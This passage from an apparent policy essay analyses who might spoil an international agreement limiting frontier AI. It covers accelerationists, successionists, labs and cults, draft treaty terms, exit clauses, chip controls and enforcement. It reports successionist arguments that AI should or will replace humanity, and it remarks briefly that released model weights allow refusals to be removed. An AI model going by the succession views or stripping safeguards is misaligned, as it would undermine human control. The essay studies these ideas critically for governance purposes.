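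In a similar case in 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting messages, because he feared that a Senate bill would force companies to give the government a way to read them. The program spread abroad, and federal investigators looked into whether he had broken export rules for about three years. By the time prosecutors dropped the case in 1996, nobody could have withdrawn the program. But PGP ran on ordinary computers, whereas few people have the chips to run a frontier model.

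### Accelerationism

Accelerationists think that technological progress, above all in AI, should go as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who used to work at Google, helped found the best-known current branch, effective accelerationism, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which he wrote with another pseudonymous author, argues from physics that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy. It claims that intelligence and markets continue this process, so people should help it along. The paper expresses "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, which brings it close to successionism. The argument is weak where it moves from what the universe tends to do to what people ought to do, since a tumour also captures energy well and that is no reason to help it grow.

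Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (October 2023) makes a moral argument against slowing AI. He argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war, so slowing it "will cost lives", and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei starts from nearly the same premise but wants to slow down. He recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

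Andreessen and those who favor delaying advanced AI differ over the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or a little under 0.4% of the world's population. Even counting only people now alive, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Andreessen seems to think that chance is already close to zero. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he argued that AI is not alive and has no motive to kill anyone, and complained that people who fear it cannot name a test that would prove them wrong. He seems mostly to doubt the risk, so evidence might change his mind, while Verdon may value the outcome differently.

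An agreement would deny accelerationists the speed they value and cost some of them money. Verdon's company, Extropic, designs a new kind of AI chip, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. Neither man appears to have said whether he would obey a treaty. Horowitz wrote in December 2023 that Andreessen's firm would support candidates who favoured a technological future and oppose those who wanted to "choke off" important technologies, and his donations since then are consistent with that. So far the firm has behaved like a transactional lobby, working through elections and asking for lenient national rules.

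### Successionism

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI by trial, error and reward), argued in a 2023 talk for a conference in Shanghai that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and not fear it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that this succession is inevitable. He said that humanity has no single authority or shared view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

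The premise that humanity has no shared view amounts to a prediction that agreements will fail. If the United States and China kept to a limit for decades, succession would not be inevitable during those decades. Even if it had to happen some day, the timing and the kind of AI that took over would still matter. Sutton has also compared calls for central control of AI to calls for central control of people, and he thinks both come from fear. The Scher draft's limits on research could bar him from much of his life's work. He does not appear to have said whether he would comply, but he could not train a frontier model by himself.

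Daniel Faggella, an American entrepreneur and writer, hopes for what he calls a worthy successor, an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future. But he thinks the current AI race is likely to produce an unworthy one, and he has called for international coordination. Evidence that humanity's replacement would be worthless could trouble Faggella, though the prospect of replacement would not by itself trouble a successionist. He might support a limit for years and turn against it only if it became permanent.

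Google co-founder Larry Page's views on digital life are known only second-hand. Elon Musk says that Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital minds. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Page saw digital life as a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Tegmark's account is better evidence than Musk's, because Musk is a competitor and tells the story to explain why he helped to start OpenAI. If Page does hold these views, they matter because he and his co-founder Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes in Google's parent company.

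In December 2026, a dispute began over a related idea, "handoverism". According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Being Against Handoverism*, Axios cited unnamed sources in reporting that many people at Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has disavowed the idea. Mowshowitz suspects that the story reflects OpenAI's messaging against a competitor, but he criticizes the whole industry. He thinks most companies know that handing over control is unwanted but have no better plan for what follows superintelligence. If he is right, companies could bring about succession even if almost none of their employees wanted it.

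### Openness as a matter of freedom

Other opponents of limits think everyone should be free to build and study AI. The Australian researcher Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing powerful models would concentrate power in whoever kept access to them and could undo some of the Enlightenment's gains. This objection is strong against rules that would let a few companies continue in secret but weaker against a ceiling that forbids everyone to train such models, although the inspectors and the two leading governments would still gain a lot of power.

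Under the Scher draft, believers in openness would lose more than access to frontier models. In 2022 the volunteer group EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, which took roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP to train, and the draft would require approval for a training run of that size. It would also make publishing a banned method an offence. No leading advocate of openness appears to have promised to obey such rules or to break them. In the United States many would probably challenge them in court first, since the constitution protects many kinds of publication.

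A company can also favour openness for business reasons. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open models would be good for the world and would keep Meta from depending on a competitor's closed system. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Meta was probably not an ideological builder in 2024.

### The laboratory that must stay at the frontier

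Anthropic's founders believe that people who worry about AI should build it anyway and stay near the front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that this helps because a careful company attracts staff and customers, and its rivals copy its practices to compete for them. He calls this the Race to the Top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that the approach works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

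Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that this is a poor trade if the best safety practices are still inadequate. The pseudonymous OpenAI employee roon has argued more broadly that organisations end up hastening AI whatever their original goal.

A halt would prevent Anthropic from building its planned products, but it would also remove the reason for racing, since no careless company would be pulling ahead. A laboratory that races for this reason should therefore be easier to bring into an agreement than an accelerationist. But Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. A verified agreement that included China would address only the worry about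 authoritarian states. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what would convince it. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. A clear answer would help show whether rivals are the main obstacle.

Amodei supports laws that would bind his own company. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would let regulators block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk, though he prefers limits based on a model's capabilities over caps on compute. He also wants coordination with China, with precautions against secret cheating, as NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reported. But he wants tighter controls on chip exports to China as well. China might refuse to coordinate on those terms, and a policy meant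 to protect the American lead would then obstruct an agreement.

### Ideology, competition or positioning

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic is willing to slow down with others but not alone.

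*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies, says that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but does not yet call for a slowdown. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan.

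On 12 September the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

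Developers can endorse a pause while giving up little. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems, about two weeks after he incorporated his own AI company. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence, and there have been some since October. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the longest stage of development, by at least six weeks. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, he called this "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

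Hours later, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it, and that pausing work on OpenAI's most capable models in September had a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported.

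Anthropic's sacrifices are smaller than they sound. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, which will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei presents its voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. He wants a law barring companies from using a much more capable new model to develop its successor for the first 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic itself will wait only 14. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this pitiful in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI is six model generations away from a critical level, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

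The timing also suited the companies. Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion in a share offering, and the elections had made legislation more likely, which gave companies good reason to help write it. OpenAI suggests basing the limits largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and any company would prefer to be regulated by a measure it had chosen. None of this shows that the companies are insincere in their proposals.

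OpenAI also shows why it is risky to assign one motive to a company. Brockman co-wrote the call for limits, but he had been a leading funder of the network that fights strict regulation, and his employees' objections stopped him from giving it more. Altman wrote that he loves "technological acceleration" but loves people more. Pearlman's argument about rival factions may fit such a company well.

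Competition seems to explain most of the companies' conduct. Anthropic weakened its promise when keeping it might have meant stopping alone, and both companies ask for rules that would bind their rivals. Belief may better explain why Anthropic builds AI at all, and positioning may explain when the companies spoke. A verified agreement covering every rival would test whether competition is the main motive. A company that only feared falling behind should welcome it, while one that found new reasons to continue would show a stronger attachment to building AI.

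### Small groups of believers

Large developers have a lot to lose by breaking the law. Some small groups with stranger beliefs have been more willing to break it, and two of them tried to do hard technical work in secret.

Claude Vorilhon, a Frenchman who calls himself Raël, founded the Raelian movement in the 1970s. Its members believe that visitors from space used science to create humanity, and that cloning is a step towards eternal life. In 1997, soon after Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, he started the company that became Clonaid, which was run by Brigitte Boisselier, a chemist and Raelian bishop. Mark Hunt, a West Virginia lawyer whose baby son had died, paid about $500,000 towards cloning the boy. Federal investigators visited the laboratory in 2001 and found a poorly equipped room in a former school. Boisselier agreed not to clone anyone in the United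 States and said the work would continue abroad.

On 27 December 2002 she announced the birth of a cloned girl. The journalist Michael Guillen tried to arrange independent DNA tests, but Clonaid never gave his experts access to the family. He gave up in early January, saying the claim might be a hoax. Clonaid claimed several more births but proved none. It had belief, money and a willingness to go abroad, but no evidence emerged that it could clone a human.

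Its announcement still made headlines around the world. A small group could similarly claim to have trained a forbidden AI model, and the parties to an agreement would have to find out whether the claim was true and whether a government was behind it.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, did far more harm. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, taught that his followers would survive a coming apocalyptic war. In 1990 he and 24 followers ran for parliament and all of them lost. The group then put more effort into weapons. It had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, including some well-trained scientists, and some estimates put its assets as high as $1 billion.

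Aum Shinrikyo's attempts at biological attacks killed nobody. Its chemical weapons programme fell far short of its plans, but its chemical attacks killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and at least 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, and injured thousands. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study for an American think tank. They found that practical skill had been much harder to acquire than textbook knowledge, and that relying on a small circle of trusted members had limited the group's expertise. But the group kept trying despite repeated failures, and the police were slow to act against a registered religion.

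The two cases suggest that conviction and money are poor substitutes for skill, and that secrecy makes skill harder to acquire. Aum also shows that a group can kill people even if it fails at most of what it attempts. Two cases cannot establish a rule, however, especially since groups that fail quietly rarely become known.

Cheaper AI could reduce the need for both money and skill. If a rented chip costs $2 an hour and sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, a training run at the Scher draft's compute limit costs about $560,000, close to what Hunt paid. Ordinary inefficiency might double or triple that. An agreement would prevent most such rentals, and the 16 chips that a group could keep without monitoring would take about two years to complete the run. But researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance had been halving roughly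 every eight months. If that continued for four years, the same 16 chips could train an equally good model in about 11 days.

Such a model would still be very far from superintelligence, but its effect on how much skill a group needs to recruit may matter sooner. Aum had to find scientists and keep them loyal, whereas a future group might get much of its expert help from an AI system. A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests and report the people who make them. Once it releases the weights, anyone with enough chips can remove the refusals and run the model where the company cannot see it.

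## When spoilers can be brought into an agreement

A potential spoiler can join an agreement and keep to it if its demands are bounded, the other parties can accept them, and its leaders can deliver their followers. RENAMO in Mozambique eventually met all three conditions. In Northern Ireland, one party's main goal seemed impossible to grant. Sinn Féin, the political ally of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), wanted a united Ireland, which unionists would not accept. The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 kept Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom but allowed a future vote to change that. Sinn Féin kept its goal and accepted this peaceful way of pursuing it. It also gained seats in a shared government and the early release of IRA prisoners.

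A party with unlimited ambitions can therefore still make limited demands. A company or government that hopes to build superintelligence one day might accept a halt if it trusted the procedure for lifting it. But if it insisted on training ever larger models during the halt, the other parties could not accept that demand without defeating the purpose of the agreement.

Sinn Féin's leaders brought most of the republican movement with them into the Good Friday Agreement. Four months later, a splinter group, the Real IRA, killed 29 people with a car bomb in Omagh, but the agreement survived.

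Governments, too, sometimes fail to make their own side comply. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, China agreed to stop producing the gas CFC-11 by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that global emissions of the gas were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the government cracked down on illegal producers. A similar violation of an AI agreement could be harder to detect, because a company's secret training run might leave no trace comparable to a gas in the air.

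### Whether everyone has to join

Many scholars of civil war have argued that a settlement should include every armed group, because those left out will try to wreck it. In *Partial Peace*, Nilsson (2008) tested this with data on 82 peace agreements in 40 internal conflicts between 1989 and 2004. She counted peace as broken when fighting between the government and a rebel group killed at least 25 people in a year. She used a Cox model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the risk that peace breaks down, and controlled for factors including the number of parties, the length and intensity of the conflict, and the presence of peacekeepers.

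Leaving a rebel group out of a peace agreement had no significant effect on whether the signatories went back to fighting each other, even when the excluded group kept fighting. In Colombia, for example, the government and a rebel group called the EPL made peace in 1991 and avoided serious fighting with each other until 2004, while two larger groups fought on. But the risk of violence involving any party, signatory or not, was 84% higher when an agreement left a group out, and a group that had not signed was about twice as likely to fight as one that had.

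Nilsson's explanation is that the signatories know which groups have not signed, expect them to fight, and allow for this when they sign. This fits Kydd and Walter's model, since an attack is little evidence of the other side's honesty or dishonesty if nobody expected that side to control the attackers.

Her main result is that she found no significant effect, which is weaker evidence than showing that there is none. The estimated harm from exclusion is also not robust. The 84% figure was no longer significant when she measured the number of parties differently, and the doubled risk was no longer significant when she accounted for power-sharing. Because she studied only conflicts in which somebody signed an agreement, she could not test whether a partial deal is better than no deal.

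Other research favours broad inclusion. According to a summary by the War Prevention Initiative, Ghais (2019) compared armed groups in Chad and the Philippines and found that those included in talks moderated their positions and kept their agreements, while excluded groups returned to violence. Ghais argues that insiders can bargain for private benefits, such as government posts and amnesties, which outsiders can get only by fighting. *Civil society in peace accords and the durability of peace*, published by Conciliation Resources, found that the risk of peace failing between signatories was 64% lower when an agreement gave civil society a role. Some of that difference may arise because governments that already expect peace to last are more willing to include churches and trade unions.

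These findings are compatible with Nilsson's, because she also found that outsiders fight more. In the Philippines, the government's 1996 agreement with one Muslim separatist group, the MNLF, largely held while a rival group fought on. But bringing one spoiler into an agreement can create another. When the government later negotiated with the rival, an MNLF faction attacked the city of Zamboanga in 2013 to protest being excluded.

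Even if every signatory kept its promise to halt work on superintelligence, all of them would be in danger if an outsider built it. The agreement would therefore need to include every country that could soon train a frontier model, but it could probably start without countries that have few chips. The signatories would have to keep checking which countries were in each group, because an outsider could acquire chips faster than most rebel movements can build an army.

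### Payments and technology

Payment is a suitable way to bring in an actor that objects to the expense of complying. The Montreal Protocol is the best-known example of a treaty that brought in such countries. The 1987 agreement required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used few CFCs got an extra ten years. China and India still stayed out, since they expected their people to buy many more refrigerators and did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused.

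In 1990 the members created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, and the members promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since collected more than $4 billion.

The protocol also banned members from importing CFCs from non-members starting in 1990, and from exporting CFCs to them starting in 1993. A non-member could avoid these limits by showing that it was complying with the protocol anyway. Every member of the United Nations has now joined. The fund and the trade limits began at almost the same time, so how much each contributed is hard to determine.

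Refrigerators could work just as well with other chemicals, so officials could estimate the extra cost of converting each factory. Nobody could use this method to estimate the cost of forgoing superintelligence. A country that expected superintelligence to bring enormous wealth might ask for an equally large payment.

Proposals for an AI agreement offer members access to computing more than cash. The MIRI Technical Governance Team suggests letting members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer states. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, Executive Council members, initially the United States and China, would pay for the regular budget. Smaller countries that joined later would also benefit from monitoring the founders had already set up. These terms should appeal to a country that wants AI for its hospitals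 and businesses and has little prospect of building frontier models itself.

The offer looks less generous on closer inspection. The draft would not by itself stop non-members from renting monitored chips in member countries over the internet, so a country could get some of the benefit without joining. It also counts permission to keep and make chips as an incentive, which a country that already has chips might see as an offer not to take them away. Neither proposal specifies how much computing a new member would get or what would happen if the two leading powers later cut it off. Guaranteeing a minimum amount of computing, with some of the chips in neutral countries, would make the promise easier to believe.

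Researchers would need a different offer. Scher and colleagues at MIRI want the coalition to fund safer work for former AI developers, partly so that a rogue state would have to pay more to hire them. They point to a precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work from 1994. Some evidence suggests that such help works. In a survey of 602 Russian scientists that Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber published in 2005, about a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq, and those with Western grants were less likely to say so.

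Many of those scientists were poor, but leading AI researchers are not. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Paying each of them $1 million would cost $5 billion a year, more than the ozone fund collected in its first three decades. The coalition could save most of that by paying only the few hundred people thought to be critical to frontier development. But money would do little to sway a researcher who sees the work as a calling. Permitted research on safety or medicine might appeal more, since some of these people could keep working on hard problems in AI.

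### Security assurances

A government that fears its rivals needs protection from them. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter reports that 20% of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with 55% of wars between states. She attributes the difference largely to the danger of disarming next to an enemy. She writes that negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, whatever the parties' goals or ideology, though she weakened this to "almost always" in her later book, *Committing to Peace*.

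If Walter is right, many parties that look ideological are mainly afraid. But outside powers may guarantee settlements that already look likely to work, which would make their guarantees seem more effective than they are. Rwanda also shows the risk of relying on promised outside help, since the peacekeepers who arrived were too few to stop the genocide.

An AI agreement would have no outside enforcer, so it would have to rely on good information. The Scher draft would give the United States and China everything that the technical body learns, and let both run their own verification. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Other members would not have the same right to the technical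 body's findings, so a fearful country such as Russia would have to trust the two powers it might fear most. Letting any member trigger a limited number of inspections without the Council's approval would help, though an obstructive member could then waste them.

### Recognition and exemptions

The experiments on sacred values suggest that symbolic concessions are worth trying with an actor that cares about its standing or holds an issue sacred. The ozone fund gives developing countries status as well as money. They hold seven of the fourteen seats on its governing committee, although developed countries provide the money.

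The Scher draft gives most members little influence. They could recommend amendments, but the Executive Council could ignore them and adopt its own. Other countries could attend some of the Council's discussions only if invited. The two leading powers want to keep decisions quick, and more vetoes could paralyse an agreement that has to respond to new technology. The two powers could still offer a rotating seat without a veto, or a formal statement that the limits do not rank countries permanently. India might find the seat more convincing than the statement.

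Sometimes a country can take part only if the others avoid settling its status. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the way Taiwan takes part in nuclear non-proliferation. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

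An exemption can satisfy an actor that objects to one consequence of the limits. The draft would let the technical body approve projects in areas such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above the training ceiling. This would answer part of Andreessen's argument that slowing AI causes deaths. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, which would help governments that fear losing secrets. But a military data centre is a good place to hide a forbidden training run, and Scher and colleagues accept that unequal checks could look unfair.

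Exemptions can shrink over time. When the Montreal Protocol's ban on the pesticide methyl bromide took effect for rich countries in 2005, the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its earlier use. By 2016, its exemptions were below 1% of that use. American farmers had to apply again for each period and show that they had no workable alternative. An exemption for medical AI could also expire unless its holder showed that a smaller or narrower model would not be adequate.

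### A right to leave

A government may be more willing to join an agreement if it knows it can leave. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory that a withdrawal clause protects a state if its circumstances change or other members leave, and that a long notice period makes it harder for others to leave suddenly for their own advantage.

The two purposes conflict. To take an invented example, suppose a wary government thinks an agreement has an 80% chance of working, and success would be worth 10 to it. If the agreement fails, perhaps because an outsider is catching up, a government that cannot leave loses 50. Joining is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the government stays out. If it could leave at once and lose only 10, joining would be worth 6. If each month of notice adds 5 to that loss, the government will join only if the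 notice period is shorter than six months.

Suppose another member secretly gains an advantage. Leaving without warning would be worth 30 to it, and staying is worth 10. Each month of notice reduces the value of leaving by 5, because its rivals can prepare, so it will leave if the notice period is shorter than four months. A five-month notice period would attract the wary government and deter this member from leaving. But if the wary government put the chance of failure at 30%, it would accept at most about two and a half months, which is too short to deter the other member.

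Finke compared the exit terms of several treaties. The table shows some of them with Finke's own proposal and the Scher draft.

| Agreement | Notice | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | The leaver explains itself to the UN Security Council |
| START (1991) | 6 months | Only for extraordinary events that threaten supreme interests |
| Paris Agreement on climate | 12 months | Nobody may give notice in the first three years |
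| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | A party at war stays bound until the war ends |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | One party's notice ends the treaty for everyone |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 4 months | Only for extraordinary events |
| Scher draft | 12 months | The leaver gives up or disables its large chip clusters |

Finke's four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements studied in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010). Finke is thinking mainly of the wary member, which would need to be free to respond before an outsider with enough chips could finish a data centre. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

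Scher and colleagues are more worried about the opportunist, a country that joins, uses its access to build up a chip industry, and then leaves. Their draft would limit chip production, restrict sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips, and make a departing country spend its 12 months helping the others to neutralise its chip sites. This should make leaving unattractive to a country that wants to race, provided it cooperates with the neutralisation. But it also removes most of the insurance, because a government that left out of fear would lose its large chip clusters while its rivals kept theirs.

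The terms would be hardest to apply to the countries that matter most. If the United States gave notice of withdrawal, Chinese officials would be among those entitled to oversee the removal of American chips. It is hard to imagine any president allowing that. Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut off the other's clusters, but these might deter a wary government from joining.

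A long notice period can also give a country time to reconsider leaving. Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the agreement's terms delayed the departure until November 2020, and Joe Biden brought the country back 107 days later. Neither AI proposal has a notice period long enough to reliably outlast a four-year presidential term.

### Agreeing on when the limits end

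Some governments may care more about whether the halt will ever end than about leaving the agreement. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on these by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The Scher draft would last indefinitely, and relaxing its limits would require the consent of both the United States and China. Its proposed conditions for doing so include a research field with years of success in making AI safe, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI further.

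These arrangements favour different spoilers. Under Finke's plan, a member that wanted the limits gone could block every proposed condition and refuse an extension. Under the Scher draft, a member that wanted to keep the limits forever, perhaps because they protected its position, could veto any change. Finke also warns that if lifting the limits required a period without AI incidents, somebody who wanted to keep them could cause one.

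Negotiators could compromise by keeping the limits in place during a dispute but requiring regular, published reviews of the evidence. The Scher draft already provides for a conference every three years. A member that doubted the danger would have a regular chance to make its case, and one that hoped for safe superintelligence would have specific conditions to work towards. Finke admits that nobody yet knows how to measure whether development has become safe enough, so negotiators should not present these conditions as a timetable.

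### Whether concessions reward obstruction

The main objection to all these offers is that they encourage actors to obstruct. If India gets a seat by refusing to sign, Brazil may refuse too. Nilsson's data include nine peace agreements in Chad. This could mean that rebellion had become a way to obtain government posts, though a weak state could also produce repeated wars and deals. Walter (2006) found that governments were less likely to make concessions to a separatist group if many other groups might later make similar demands.

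Payments can increase the harm they are meant to stop. Under a United Nations climate scheme, factories could earn valuable credits by destroying a powerful greenhouse gas they produced as waste. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported in 2015 that some Russian plants generated unprecedented amounts of waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it. If governments promised to compensate owners for every idle AI chip, companies might buy more chips before the agreement took effect.

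The parties to an agreement can decide in advance which demands are legitimate. In Northern Ireland, political parties had to accept six principles before they could join the talks, including peaceful methods and disarmament that independent monitors could verify. The British and Irish governments admitted Sinn Féin in September 1997, after an IRA ceasefire, and briefly suspended the party the following February when police blamed the IRA for two killings. The rules did not prevent all obstruction. The IRA took until 2005 to finish disarming, and many unionists complained that it was winning concessions by delaying.

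One useful test of a concession in an AI agreement is whether the parties could give it to every other member. They could offer everyone cheap access to existing models, protection for military secrets and a hearing before the rules change, but not an exemption from the training ceiling or a secret data centre. If cooperative countries receive the same benefits as difficult ones, a country gains little by obstructing. Extending concessions to everyone makes the agreement more expensive, but the ozone fund did much the same, helping eligible developing countries whether or not they had held out.

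The parties could also compensate owners only for chips they held before negotiations began. A fixed date would remove the incentive to stockpile, but it would favour whoever was ahead at the time. India made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If the United States and China alone wrote the list of legitimate demands, other countries could reasonably suspect that it protected those two. They would have more reason to accept the list if they had helped to write it before anyone knew which country would object.

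### Ideological actors that no offer reaches

Some ideological actors could still join. A successionist such as Faggella might accept limits that could later end. An accelerationist who doubts the danger might change his mind after an accident. Believers in openness might accept a ceiling if it bound governments and large companies as strictly as everyone else. The ban on publishing some research would still be a serious obstacle for them.

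The instruments fail with people who believe that limiting AI is wrong under any conditions and would feel insulted by compensation. Exemptions and review dates offer them nothing, because they object to any agreement at all. The instruments also fail with a leader who wants superintelligence to dominate other countries and is willing to accept the risk. The other parties could never grant that leader's demand, even if it is clear. MIRI expects some powerful actors to be in this second group.

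Most people with such beliefs could not train a frontier model. A head of government or a founder who controls a majority of a company's votes might be able to, but the people around them may be easier to persuade.

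## When spoilers can be contained, and for how long

Some leaders may want superintelligence so much that no offer would bring them into an agreement. The other parties can go ahead without these leaders and limit what they can do, a strategy Stedman calls the departing train. The UN could leave the Khmer Rouge out of Cambodia's election because the election did not need them. An AI agreement could also start without a hostile government, but it might collapse if that government built superintelligence even once. The members would have to keep the means of building it away from the spoiler for as long as the agreement's limits lasted.

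### Denying chips

Chips are the easiest thing to withhold because so few companies can make them. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, American companies, mainly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all the processors in a couple of plants. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for the fast memory the chips need. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined an agreement, the team thinks an outsider would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. The chips it already had would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

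This conclusion depends on China being a member. American controls on chip sales to China show how much can leak when a large country is outside. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

China also makes its own chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese producer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia sells millions. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine for printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The machine had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. These figures are about a year old or more, and Chinese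 production has probably grown since.

Chip controls would work better under an agreement that included China, because Chinese customs officers and chipmakers would help enforce them, but some chips would still be smuggled. Suppose smuggling fell by 99% from the 2024 estimate, to 1,400 chips a year, and one group collected a whole year's supply. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, the group would reach the Scher draft's ceiling in about eight days. A training run a thousand times larger, closer in scale to the biggest runs of 2025, would take more than 22 years. Chip controls therefore can't prevent every violation of such a low ceiling, but they could keep a smuggler far from the frontier for as long as frontier training needs this much compute.

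In the meantime, every advanced chip that Nvidia sells to China under licence adds to the stock that inspectors would later have to find.

### From sanctions to force

The coalition would need harsher measures if a country obtained chips anyway, or misused the ones it had. The MIRI team would ban imports of AI services from non-members, partly because companies that ignored the limits could otherwise undercut those that obeyed them. The coalition could then impose trade sanctions and visa bans, freeze assets, and appeal to the UN Security Council. Sanctions may not be enough, and Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

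Article XII of the draft treaty allows members to take "Protective Actions" as a last resort. These include cyberattacks on an AI project, seizure of its chips and military strikes on its hardware. A member could take them against any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, if it had credible evidence that the target was trying to build superintelligence or was about to. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate. The member would publish its reasons, name the activities and equipment it was targeting, and stop once the threat had ended. It could not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government.

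Yudkowsky made a similar proposal in *TIME* in 2023, writing that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (cited in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). Treaties usually leave such threats unstated. Scher and colleagues put theirs in writing because they think a clear threat deters better, and because written conditions might prevent misuse.

A member could act on its own judgement without a prior vote, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues hope that members would wait for the dispute procedure, which gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. But a mistake by one member's intelligence service could still start a war.

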